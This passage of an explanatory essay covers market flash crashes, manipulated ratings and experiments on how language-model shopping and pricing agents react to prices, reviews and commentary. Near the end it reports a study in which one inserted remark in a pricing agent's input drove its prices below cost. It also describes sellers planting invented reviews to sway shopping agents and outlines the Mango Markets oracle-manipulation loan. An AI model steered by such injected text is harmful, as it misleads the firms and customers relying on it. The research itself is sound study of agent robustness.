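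CME gave the pause much of the credit, writing in a reply to the joint report that it had let participants provide badly needed liquidity (quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Although the exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, the explanation is plausible. Participants could not have investigated the fall in five seconds, but they could add offers to buy without the next sale immediately using up each one. Nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, though, and it did not stop the collapse in individual shares, which went on for another 15 minutes.

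### A false report in April 2013

No news explained the fall in prices on May 6, 2010, but the fall on April 23, 2013, followed a false news report. At 1:07 p.m. a message on the Associated Press's Twitter account reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1% within about three minutes.

Many news reports blamed programs that scan headlines and trade on certain words. Such programs existed, but the public record does not show how much of the selling came from them, from programs that responded only to the falling price, or from people. Hackers had taken over the account. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors later charged several alleged members. The Associated Press and the White House soon denied the report, and the market recovered within minutes.

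The sellers may have been acting reasonably. If a real attack would have lowered share prices by 5%, a fall of 1% is the right response for traders who give the report a one-in-five chance of being true. That is not a high estimate for a message from a major news agency. A program that waited for certainty would have sold too late if the report had been accurate.

However, the message had caused the fall in prices, so the fall was almost no additional evidence that the message was true, and treating it as confirmation would have been a mistake. An agent that read the message and then checked the market would have found shares dropping, and one that noticed the drop and searched for a reason would have found the message. In both cases, the message and the drop would have seemed to support each other.

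Other journalists offered a better check, since many of them work at the White House. If there had been explosions, the probability that none of them would report anything for three minutes might be 5%. If there had been no explosions, their silence was practically certain. If the odds that the report was true started at 1 to 4, three minutes of silence would reduce them to 1 to 80. The silence is strong evidence because dozens of reporters would have heard the explosions. Missing news is weaker evidence when the event is an ordinary jump in a share price.

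### Funds without a reference price in August 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, such as the shares in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket. If the price falls too far below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds, so they have to know what those shares are worth.

On the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, so many people wanted to sell that many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. Dealers' systems were receiving current, falling prices for funds, but for many of the shares those funds held they had only Friday's closing price. The published S&P 500 index also used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened, which made the market look healthier than it was.

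With no reliable value for the baskets, many dealers offered to buy funds only at very low prices or stopped trading them. Investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, kept adding to the selling. In a research note that December, SEC staff reported that SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was down 7.8% at its lowest point, while IVV, another fund that held the same 500 companies, was down about 26%.

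Shares had a real reason to fall. The main Chinese share index had dropped by more than 8% that day, and investors worldwide were worried about China's economy. But this news cannot explain the difference between two funds with the same holdings. Even an observer who didn't know what the 500 companies were worth could have seen that at least one of the two prices was wrong. If both lows had come at the same moment, someone who bought IVV and sold SPY could have expected to gain about 25% when the prices came back together.

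Few traders could collect this gain. Those who tried risked having one of the trades cancelled, as in 2010, or being unable to trade one fund while the other kept moving. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities that day. The halts were designed to calm the market, but they made it even harder for dealers to price and hedge the funds. The distortion faded over the morning as the underlying shares began to trade normally and dealers could value the baskets again.

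### Price oracles and Mango Markets

Those dealers knew that they lacked prices, but a lending program on a blockchain usually cannot detect when it lacks them. It cannot look up anything outside the blockchain, so it relies on a price oracle, like the one that settled Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. A typical oracle publishes a median or average of several exchanges' prices every few seconds, or whenever the result has changed enough.

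An oracle can mislead a program by reporting trades that never happened, or by accurately reporting a price that applies only to small amounts. A token may trade at 50 cents because somebody has just bought everything offered below that price. A lender that values 400 million tokens at 50 cents each assumes it could sell them all for $200 million, but the first few sales might push the price back to 4 cents.

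Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that approved loans automatically, failed to guard against a sudden price move in October 2022. The oracle price of MNGO, the platform's own token, rose to many times its earlier level within an hour. The platform's program had no way to check why the price had risen. It valued each customer's position at the oracle price and let the customer borrow against it.

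The cause was a trader named Avraham Eisenberg. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the token's price, and prosecutors say he used contracts on the token as collateral to borrow about $110 million. For example, in round numbers, a trader with contracts on 400 million tokens would have a paper profit of $184 million if the price rose from 4 to 50 cents. A platform that lends 60 cents against each dollar would let the trader withdraw $110 million in other currencies. When the token's price falls back, the profit disappears, but the trader still has the withdrawn money.

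The people who controlled the platform eventually paused it. Eisenberg, who called the scheme a "successful and legal trading strategy", returned about $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

In April 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the two commodities convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge vacated them because the government had not sufficiently connected the trading to New York, where it held the trial. Vacating them on that ground did not clear Eisenberg of manipulating the price, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still bring the vacated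 charges again.

The judge based the acquittal on the lack of a false statement. The government had argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable when he pressed the "borrow" button. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything. The judge also reasoned that borrowing there carried no promise to repay, since the platform had no terms of service.

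Prosecutors appealed in a brief dated December 22. They argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared the platform's code to the software banks use to approve loans, arguing that a borrower can still defraud a bank that uses such software.

The ruling gives only limited support to the view, held by some supporters of blockchain finance, that "code is law", meaning that anything a program permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not treat what Mango's code allowed as relevant to the trades on other exchanges that moved the oracle. For a lending program, the judge's description of the facts matters more than the legal outcome. The program's own rule granted a loan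 based on a short-lived price, so no one had to lie to get it.

### One exchange's prices in October 2025

Mango's program relied on outside prices and greatly overvalued collateral. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, made the opposite error in October 2025, when it relied on prices from its own market and greatly undervalued some collateral.

On October 10, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrencies fell steeply. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. When their collateral no longer covered the risk, exchanges' systems liquidated, or forcibly closed, their positions. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations across the industry within a day.

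During the fall, three tokens that Binance accepted as collateral became much cheaper there than elsewhere. One was Ethena's USDe, which is designed to stay near one dollar. It dropped to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other large markets. Suppose a trader had pledged 100 USDe against a debt of $80. If the price on Binance fell from 98 cents to 65, the collateral's value would fall from $98 to $65 and Binance's system would liquidate the trader, even though the tokens would still cover the debt at another exchange's price. If the system then sold the tokens on Binance, their price there would fall further, putting other traders at risk of liquidation.

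The gap closed in less than an hour as the tokens recovered. Binance later paid affected users about $283 million and changed how it calculated the tokens' value so that a brief shortage of buyers on its own market would affect it less.

These facts are well established, but the cause of the gap is disputed. Some traders alleged a deliberate attack. Binance had announced a few days earlier that it would change how it priced two of the tokens, which would have given an attacker a reason to act before the change. Nobody has publicly proved that an attack took place, and panicked selling into a market that dealers had mostly left could have produced the same prices.

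The mispriced tokens, which others blamed for the whole crash, more likely added a second round of liquidations to one already under way. Binance said that the broad market had reached its low about 15 minutes before the tokens lost their value. Binance is not a neutral source, but anyone can check the times of trades, and a fall in the tokens cannot have caused a low that came before it.

### Rules, beliefs and the falls nobody investigates

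Most of the systems in these cases did not form beliefs that they could update on evidence. The selling program in 2010 did not take into account what other traders might know, and Mango's program did not assess how credible a thirteenfold or twofold rise in a token was. Their failures are good evidence that some inputs, such as trading volume or the last price in a thin market, are unsafe to rely on alone. These failures do not show how an agent that weighs several explanations would have done. Staff at the firms that stopped trading in 2010 did weigh explanations, but they could not tell within a few minutes whether the prices were real.

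There is no publicly documented case from 2026 in which investigators established what AI agents that reason about causes, such as those built on language models, concluded when they met a sudden market move. Automated trading may have caused bitcoin's fall on Kraken, but this is unconfirmed, and such trading need not involve an agent of this kind.

These cases are also a misleading sample, because a fall counts as a flash crash only if the price recovers, and regulators seldom write long reports about a share that drops 5% and stays there. Suppose that out of 100 sudden falls without news, the price recovers by 5% in 20 cases and drops by a further 2% in the other 80. An agent that studied only the 20 recoveries would conclude that it should always buy. If it bought in all 100 cases, it would gain 5% twenty times and lose 2% eighty times, for an average loss of 0.6%.

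## What does a sudden change in a rating reveal?

Prices recovered after most of these crashes partly because people could make money by buying what had become too cheap, but people earn nothing by correcting an average rating. Suppose a product has 200 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, and 40 people post one-star reviews in a day. The average drops to about 3.9. A buyer who knows the product is good can still order it, but the order doesn't change the rating. It would take 280 five-star reviews to bring the average back to 4.5, because each is only half a star above that level, while a one-star review is three and a half stars below it.

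Posting a false rating usually costs less than making a false trade, and copying other people's ratings doesn't get more expensive as more people do it. A plain average also doesn't show when the reviews were posted or who wrote them, so a product rated 3.9 may always have been mediocre or may have been excellent until yesterday. One more review hardly moves the average of 200 reviews, so a sudden fall means that many people posted at about the same time, and the agent has to work out why.

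### Honest raters and an arbitrary start

A rating can become inaccurate even when everyone votes honestly. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote, or no artificial vote. The three groups were equally good on average, so any later difference between them had to come from the artificial vote.

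An early up-vote made later up-votes 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. Early down-votes did not build up in the same way, because users tended to correct them by voting the comment up. People will evidently correct a rating they think is unfair without being paid, but these users did so only when the rating was too low. On a site like this one, an unexplained rise is therefore more likely than a fall to come partly from users following earlier votes.

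The size of the effect probably depends on how few votes each comment received. According to UPI (2013), users cast 308,515 votes in total, or about three per comment, so one artificial vote was a large part of the rating later readers saw.

Popularity can snowball even further. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. Others were divided into eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and the same songs didn't win in every world, as they should have if quality alone decided success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but anything else could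 happen.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Download counts are easier to distort this way than star ratings, because people download only songs they have tried, and they tend to try what is popular. An agent should therefore be more cautious about a sudden jump in a "most popular" list than about an equally sudden change in what buyers say after using a product.

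### Bought praise

Sellers can also buy good early ratings. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the money through PayPal. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. The researchers identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting there and tracked their ratings and sales.

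The paper's cost formula explains why sellers do this. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. With fees and sales tax, a bought review costs the seller about $19, mostly the value of the product given away. Each extra sale earns about $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. Attacking a rival is less attractive because the seller would have to pay at least the rival's full price for each review, and the customers who left the rival might go to any of its competitors. Sites where people can post without buying don't have this protection.

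*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* reports that in the weeks after recruitment of fake reviewers began, the average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The rise in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks. Once recruitment stopped, the weekly average fell from 4.4 to 4.1 over eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews increased.

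The ratings fell partly because the bought five-star reviews had stopped arriving. But they ended up lower than before the campaigns, which suggests that the campaigns had attracted buyers who were then disappointed. An agent that sees a burst of praise followed by falling ratings should suspect that the later reviews are closer to the truth.

Sellers often cut prices and advertised more during a campaign, which could also have raised sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletion lost most of the benefit but otherwise behaved like the rest. Compared with their products, the other sellers' products improved in sales rank by about 16%.

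The usual signs of a genuine review offer little protection. These reviewers had bought the products, and sellers encouraged them to write at length and add photographs. The products already had slightly better ratings than their competitors when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers. Amazon deleted more than 40% of the products' reviews, but on average it took over 100 days. An agent that checks a rating a week after a jump will therefore usually see it before the platform has corrected it. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* describes a similar delay in Apple's App Store, where manipulated reviews helped an app's ranking for about a month and the correction could take up to six months.

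Distrusting every high rating is not a solution either. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, another study of Amazon, points out that fake reviews also harm buyers who have learned to doubt ratings, because these buyers pass over good products.

### Organised complaints

Coordinated negative reviews, or "review bombing", are more often a protest than a way to make money. *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026) studied 89 episodes on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. For about 80% of the affected games, fewer than one in five reviews were normally negative. In the median episode, more than half were negative. Most episodes happened over a year after the game's release, so early technical faults rarely explain them.

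The participants were real customers. Steam lets people review only games they own, and reviewers during these episodes had typically played for about 125 hours, compared with about 100 for other reviewers. Only about a tenth of them joined more than one episode. An agent that checked the reviewers would have confirmed that they were real customers with a long history, but it would still have known little about why they had all posted at once.

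Only some of their complaints mattered to buyers. Several games received negative reviews because of their developers' statements about the war in Ukraine. But in the largest episode, with about 100,000 reviews over 44 days, *War Thunder* players objected that the game had made items much harder to get without paying, which somebody deciding whether to start playing would want to know.

Valve, which runs Steam, said in 2017 that a game's score generally returned to its earlier level after a review bomb, according to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*. When the score did not return, Valve believed that the issue behind the review bomb had made later buyers less happy with the game. If so, waiting for new buyers' reviews is a useful test of whether a drop reflects lower satisfaction among buyers. A developer quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat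 Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts* (2017) objected that an older game may no longer have enough new buyers.

Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 90% of a game's 1,000 reviews are positive and 300 negative ones arrive, which lowers the score to 69%. Even if 90% of later reviews are positive, the score needs 4,100 more reviews to reach 85%. That takes most of a year at 100 reviews a week and almost eight years at ten. An agent should therefore look at the reviews posted since the burst, not at whether the overall score has recovered.

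In 2019 Valve began excluding "off-topic" review bombs from games' overall review scores on Steam. GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores* explains that reviews are off-topic if they focus on something Valve considers unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy, including a game's copy protection. Some buyers care about copy protection, so an agent acting for one of them should read the excluded reviews, which remain visible.

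Valve excludes every review posted during a review bomb because it can't read them all. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* notes that this excludes legitimate reviews too. Of the 292,916 reviews in the episodes Ribeiro studied, 43% were positive.

### How AI shopping agents respond to ratings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what makes AI agents choose a product. Each page displayed eight products, and the agent had to buy one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, then estimated how much each affected the agent's choice. The table below is for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The middle row follows from the study's fitted formula.

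| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These are strong responses to a difference of a tenth of a star. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average ratings of two equally good products with 200 reviews each will differ by more than that about a third of the time by chance. GPT-4.1 would then choose the higher-rated one about twice as often as before.

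The agents saw a product's average rating and number of reviews, but not when the reviews had arrived, so they could not distinguish a product that had always been rated 3.9 from one that had fallen to 3.9 overnight. The experiment therefore measured how they respond to different rating levels, not to a sudden change.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruder trick in a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, where AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put invented reviews and claims of popularity, such as having over 50,000 satisfied customers, in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, and the manipulative businesses typically averaged less than one payment out of a possible three. Two smaller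 models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, paid businesses more when they made such claims.

An agent can dismiss a boast in a seller's description because it knows the seller wrote it. Reviews the seller bought are harder to discount because they are averaged with honest ones in the shop's rating. An agent that ignores the boast may still respond strongly when bought reviews raise the rating by a tenth of a star.

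Developers have since released stronger models, and these results may not apply to them. Allouah and colleagues found that even the change from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release substantially altered which products the model bought.

### Forty one-star reviews

Suppose the product with 200 reviews is a power supply, and 10 of those reviewers, or 5%, received a dead unit. The 40 new reviewers all report a dead unit, and nobody else posts that day. If an agent estimates the chance that the next unit will be dead by pooling all 240 reviews, it gets 50 / 240, or 21%.

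If the 40 are **independent buyers** whose units came from many different recent shipments, 21% is far too low. At the old rate of 5%, 40 bad reports in a row would be practically impossible, so the product must have changed, perhaps because the maker switched to a cheaper part. The old reviews then describe a product the shop no longer sells. Disappointed buyers write more reviews, but even if they are five times as likely to write one, the chance of 40 complaints and no praise is below 1 in 1,000 unless more than half of the new units are dead.

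If the 40 bought units from **one faulty batch**, their reports are strong evidence about that batch but count as only one bad batch in the maker's record. Suppose 90% of the batch is dead and it makes up a quarter of the remaining stock. The chance of receiving a dead unit is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 26%. If the shop withdraws the batch and this was the only bad one of 21 so far, a unit from a future batch has about a 9% chance of being dead. The agent would therefore learn more from the batch number on the box than from another hundred reviews.

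If **one organised group** invented the complaints, they are not evidence about the power supply, and the chance stays at 5%. If only buyers can post, 40 false reviews of a $25 product would cost the group $1,000, unless its members already owned the product or could return it. But organised complaints can be true. Suppose somebody in a forum of 10,000 owners asks everyone with a dead unit to post a review, and 40 do. All 40 are honest, but at the usual failure rate of 5%, about 500 members would have dead units, so the reviews are not evidence that the product has become worse.

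| Who posted the 40 reviews | Chance that the next unit is dead |
|---|---|
| Independent buyers of recent units | Probably over 50% |
| Buyers from one faulty batch, still a quarter of the stock | 26% |
| Buyers from one faulty batch, since withdrawn | 9% |
| An organised group with false complaints | 5% |

The displayed average is 3.9 in every row. Under Allouah and colleagues' formula, a fall from 4.5 to 3.9 would reduce the share of agents choosing the product from 10% to less than 1% for all three models. This is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the formula to modest changes. The response would be sensible if the buyers were independent, but if they were an organised group, their 40 false posts would cut an honest seller's sales to such agents by more than nine-tenths.

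## How do language-model agents read prices and market commentary?

The shopping agents responded strongly to a rating without knowing how it had come about. In trading experiments, language-model agents have often made the opposite mistake and ignored what other traders' actions had revealed. The clearest evidence comes from Hansen and Lee, who replaced the 32 London professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's experiment with four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

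### Valuing an asset as if nobody else had traded

As before, the asset is worth $100 or nothing, and private signals are right 70% of the time. In the version where everyone knows that an event has occurred, traders should always follow their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In most of their other decisions, the models followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. In about 9% of decisions they traded against the trend whatever their signal, and they never herded. Their written explanations help to show why. In one round, after earlier sales had pushed the price down to $15.52, an agent considering a bad signal wrote that there was still a 30% chance of $100, so the asset was worth $30 and "buying remains profitable".

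The 30% is right for the signal alone, but the agent should also have used the price. At $15.52, earlier trades had already lowered the odds of $100 to 9 to 49. A bad signal multiplies these odds by 3/7, which gives 27 to 343, or 7.3%. The asset was therefore worth $7.30 to this agent, and it should have sold. The asset would have been worth $30 to an agent with a good signal.

The table below shows what an agent does if it always values the asset at $70 after a good signal and $30 after a bad one.

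| Purchases minus sales so far | Price | Correct value with a good signal | Correct value with a bad signal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $15.52 | $30.00 | $7.30 | Buys with either signal |
| −1 | $30.00 | $50.00 | $15.52 | Buys with a good signal, sees no gain in trading with a bad one |
| 0 | $50.00 | $70.00 | $30.00 | Buys with a good signal, sells with a bad one |
| +1 | $70.00 | $84.48 | $50.00 | Sells with a bad signal, sees no gain in trading with a good one |
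| +2 | $84.48 | $92.70 | $70.00 | Sells with either signal |

The correct decision in every row is to buy with a good signal and sell with a bad one. The agent's mistake does not affect its trades while the price stays between $30 and $70.

That probably explains the models' results in the version where an event is uncertain and the price stays near $50. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, while the professionals did so in 51%. Hansen and Lee call such decisions rational, but the models never herded, even though herding would have been profitable in 37% of cases.

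In an example from Hansen and Lee's June 2026 slides, the price was $61.77 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 had a bad signal, valued the asset at $30 and chose to sell. But a trader who knows that an event has occurred should infer from the earlier trades that the asset is worth $83 even with a bad signal, so the agent should have bought.

The professionals also missed most of these chances. Herding would have been profitable in about 40% of their decisions, but they herded in about 4%. The models did better than the professionals mainly because they traded consistently and made no outright errors, such as selling on a good signal and buying on a bad one.

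Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at $50 whatever anyone did, much like the example of factories approving a supplier. The models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although copying others would have been more profitable in about a third of cases.

Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the explanations. It classified 63% as calculating the asset's value from the private signal alone. The share was over 99% for the two Claude models but under 5% for Llama 3, whose explanations mentioned beliefs and market trends more often. Llama 3 still followed its private signals almost every time, so an agent can ignore other traders without making this calculation.

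### Better instructions and reversed colours

Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding was optimal. In the uncertain version, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. But herding was now optimal in 82% of decisions, so they still often failed to herd when they should have. They also began to trade against the trend in about 7% of decisions.

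Hansen and Lee treat this as a stand-in for how a financial firm would tune its own agents. A firm in a real market would have a harder job because it would not know when following others is right.

Another test changed only the names of the private signals, which were originally white for good and blue for bad. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference. When red meant good and green meant bad, the share of decisions in which agents followed their signals fell to 51%, even though the instructions clearly explained the meanings.

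When the colours were reversed, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision. Llama 3 often bought with either signal, apparently because it still treated green as a positive sign. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro behaved much as they had before the reversal. Nobody tested the professionals with the reversed colours, so people might have made mistakes too.

### Do newer models infer more from prices?

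Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with 2026 models. The closest test is *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), which put three AI traders in a prediction market and gave each one part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. Their combined information always settled the question, so if the traders could infer what the others knew from their trades, the price of the correct answer should have approached 100%.

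Galanis ran 1,772 such markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the two easier kinds of question, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%. The probability was 73% in the third kind and 50% in the hardest, no better than chance.

The hardest kind is based on a puzzle about three people who can see each other's faces but not their own. All three faces are dirty, and somebody announces that at least one is. Anyone who saw two clean faces would know that her own was dirty, so if nobody speaks up, they all learn that at least two are dirty. After a second silence, they learn that all three are. Each step requires thinking about what the others would have done if they had known something different. Most people manage no more than two such steps, and the models had a similar limit.

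In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier kinds of question but not on the hardest. On the hardest kind, fewer of their markets ended with prices strongly favoring the wrong answer, and more ended near 50%. That is still better for an outside observer, because a price near 50% doesn't mislead anyone.

Language models can therefore learn from other traders' actions, at least when the inference takes few steps. Galanis also told each trader how possible trades would change the price, so it had less to calculate. Hansen and Lee's result may not hold for current models, but these models may still misinterpret some prices. In Galanis's hardest markets, the arbitrary starting price affected the outcome, though it had no detectable effect on average. Telling the agents which factors had helped in earlier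 markets did not improve their results.

### Bubbles when the value is known

Other experiments give agents enough information to calculate the asset's value themselves. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a share that paid either 0.4 or 1 unit of cash each round with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. Cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units, and the experimenters bought it back for that amount at the end.

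People often create bubbles in such markets. In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units away from the asset's value of 14. Henning and colleagues filled other markets with 20 copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about one unit of 14. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. With GPT-3.5 the price kept rising, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro it was well below 14 but later recovered. When all six models traded together, two of three markets stayed near 14 and the third had a noticeable bubble.

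*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen models in almost the same market and reached a less reassuring conclusion. On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, but the models differed widely. The typical error was about 11 units with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B, and about 7 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from their choice of models.

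Ouyang and Sui also found that agents expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% price rise in the previous round, agents raised their forecast of the return ten rounds ahead by about 6 percentage points, although the share's value was constant and they had the figures to calculate it.

The agents recorded their plans and observations in every round, and another model scored these notes for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote more about following the trend and about buying overpriced shares to resell them. So at least some agents seem to have recognised the bubble and tried to profit from it. The evidence is indirect, because even a price of 15 counts as a bubble here, and an agent's notes may not describe what determined its trades.

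Price bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to follow trends, and shrank when they told the agents to focus on the share's value. A firm can therefore use prompts to influence how its agents react to a rising price. But the instruction to focus on value was good advice only because these agents could calculate the true value.

An agent that knows the value may still have good reason to follow the trend. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in a market where six agents earn money by forecasting the price. The price depends on the forecasts:

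price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset's true value is 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, but if five forecast 100 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 92. An agent earns nothing if its forecast misses the price by more than 7, so the agent that knows the true value gets no reward for using it.

The most advanced models settled on 60 when they traded with copies of themselves. When they traded with trend followers, they began to follow trends too, which could increase both their profits and the market's volatility. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of agents ran on models that produce bubbles on their own. An agent's forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what it thinks an asset is worth, since it may be predicting what other agents will do.

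Hansen and Lee's agents had to infer the asset's value from trades, while Henning's only had to divide two numbers to get it. This difference explains some of the apparent conflict over how rational AI traders are. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), traders built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini models received a value for the asset and traded on the gap between it and the price, which made the price more accurate. The paper also raises the question of what happens if that shared information is wrong. The same trades would then presumably push the price away from the true value.

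*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, where buyers and sellers make offers to each other and have to discover the right price through trading. Markets of AI agents approached that price less reliably than human markets did, with large differences between model families.

### Popular shares and popular songs

People tend to buy shares that suddenly attract attention. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) simulated a year of trading by AI agents with various personalities. When some shares suddenly became prominent, the agents' buying fell by 45%. Garcia attributes this mainly to the agents' scepticism, and suggests that their training data contains more advice about how people should invest than descriptions of how they do.

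But trading costs rose at the same time, and some agents gave this as their reason for not buying. Among those with a personality drawn to popular shares, 61% of the explanations for holding mentioned the higher costs. The drop in buying is therefore partly a sensible response to costs, and doesn't show how the agents would respond to popularity alone.

Agents that recommended songs behaved very differently. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Salganik, Dodds and Watts's music experiment for thirteen models. Each agent saw 48 unfamiliar song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some versions of the experiment, it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

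Visible counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices more than they had shifted people's downloads. By the study's measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as in people when the songs were in random order and four times as large when the most popular came first. In all thirteen models, with popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did.

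More capable models herded less. GPT-5's shift was close to the human one when the popular songs came first, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to the songs and the models only read lyrics.

The difference in tasks may explain why these agents herded and Hansen and Lee's did not. Each song agent could read the lyrics of only four songs, so the counts were its main evidence about the other 44. Choosing a popular song also cost nothing extra, whereas a share gets more expensive as others buy it. Hansen and Lee's prompt also included the signal's exact accuracy, which makes it easy for an agent to calculate a value of $30 or $70 without considering anything else.

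The way an experiment presents the majority's view can affect how much agents herd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which a model saw how many others had chosen each answer. When agents had to learn each other's views through discussion instead, the herding shrank and sometimes disappeared. The paper suggests that models may have recognised the original setup as a classic psychology experiment and behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Agents may also have herded less because it is harder to tell what the majority thinks from a discussion than from a count.

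### One sentence about demand

A company's pricing agent may read market commentary along with rivals' prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether changing only how market information was presented could influence such an agent. In their simulation, two or three firms sold similar products, and a model set each firm's price for 300 rounds. They altered one firm's input by writing numbers in another format, listing the firms in another order, or adding a short remark about the market. None of these changes included an instruction about what price to set.

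The agents already had the figures that determined demand, and demand never changed, so the added remarks were not evidence of anything. Yet a remark that demand was weakening had some of the largest effects. The table converts the study's index into the two firms' average profits as a percentage of what they would earn under ordinary competition.

| Model | Profit without the remark | Profit with the remark |
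|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 131% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 130% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 137% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 92% | −97% |

A profit of 0% means the firms roughly covered their costs, and a negative profit means they sold below cost. Customers benefited from the low prices while they lasted.

The damage spread to rivals whose information nobody had altered. In markets with two firms, the other firm's price moved by 83% to 99% as much as the target's. That may have been reasonable, because a firm has to respond to a competitor's low price whether or not the competitor has a good reason for it. An observer who saw both prices fall might conclude that the two firms had separately noticed weaker demand, even though one sentence in one firm's input had caused both changes.

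Neutral remarks had much smaller effects, so the models were mostly responding to the remarks' meaning, not just to the extra text. But they didn't always respond in the expected direction. A remark that the market was stabilising reduced GPT-4o-mini's profits almost as much as the gloomy one did, but it hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5.

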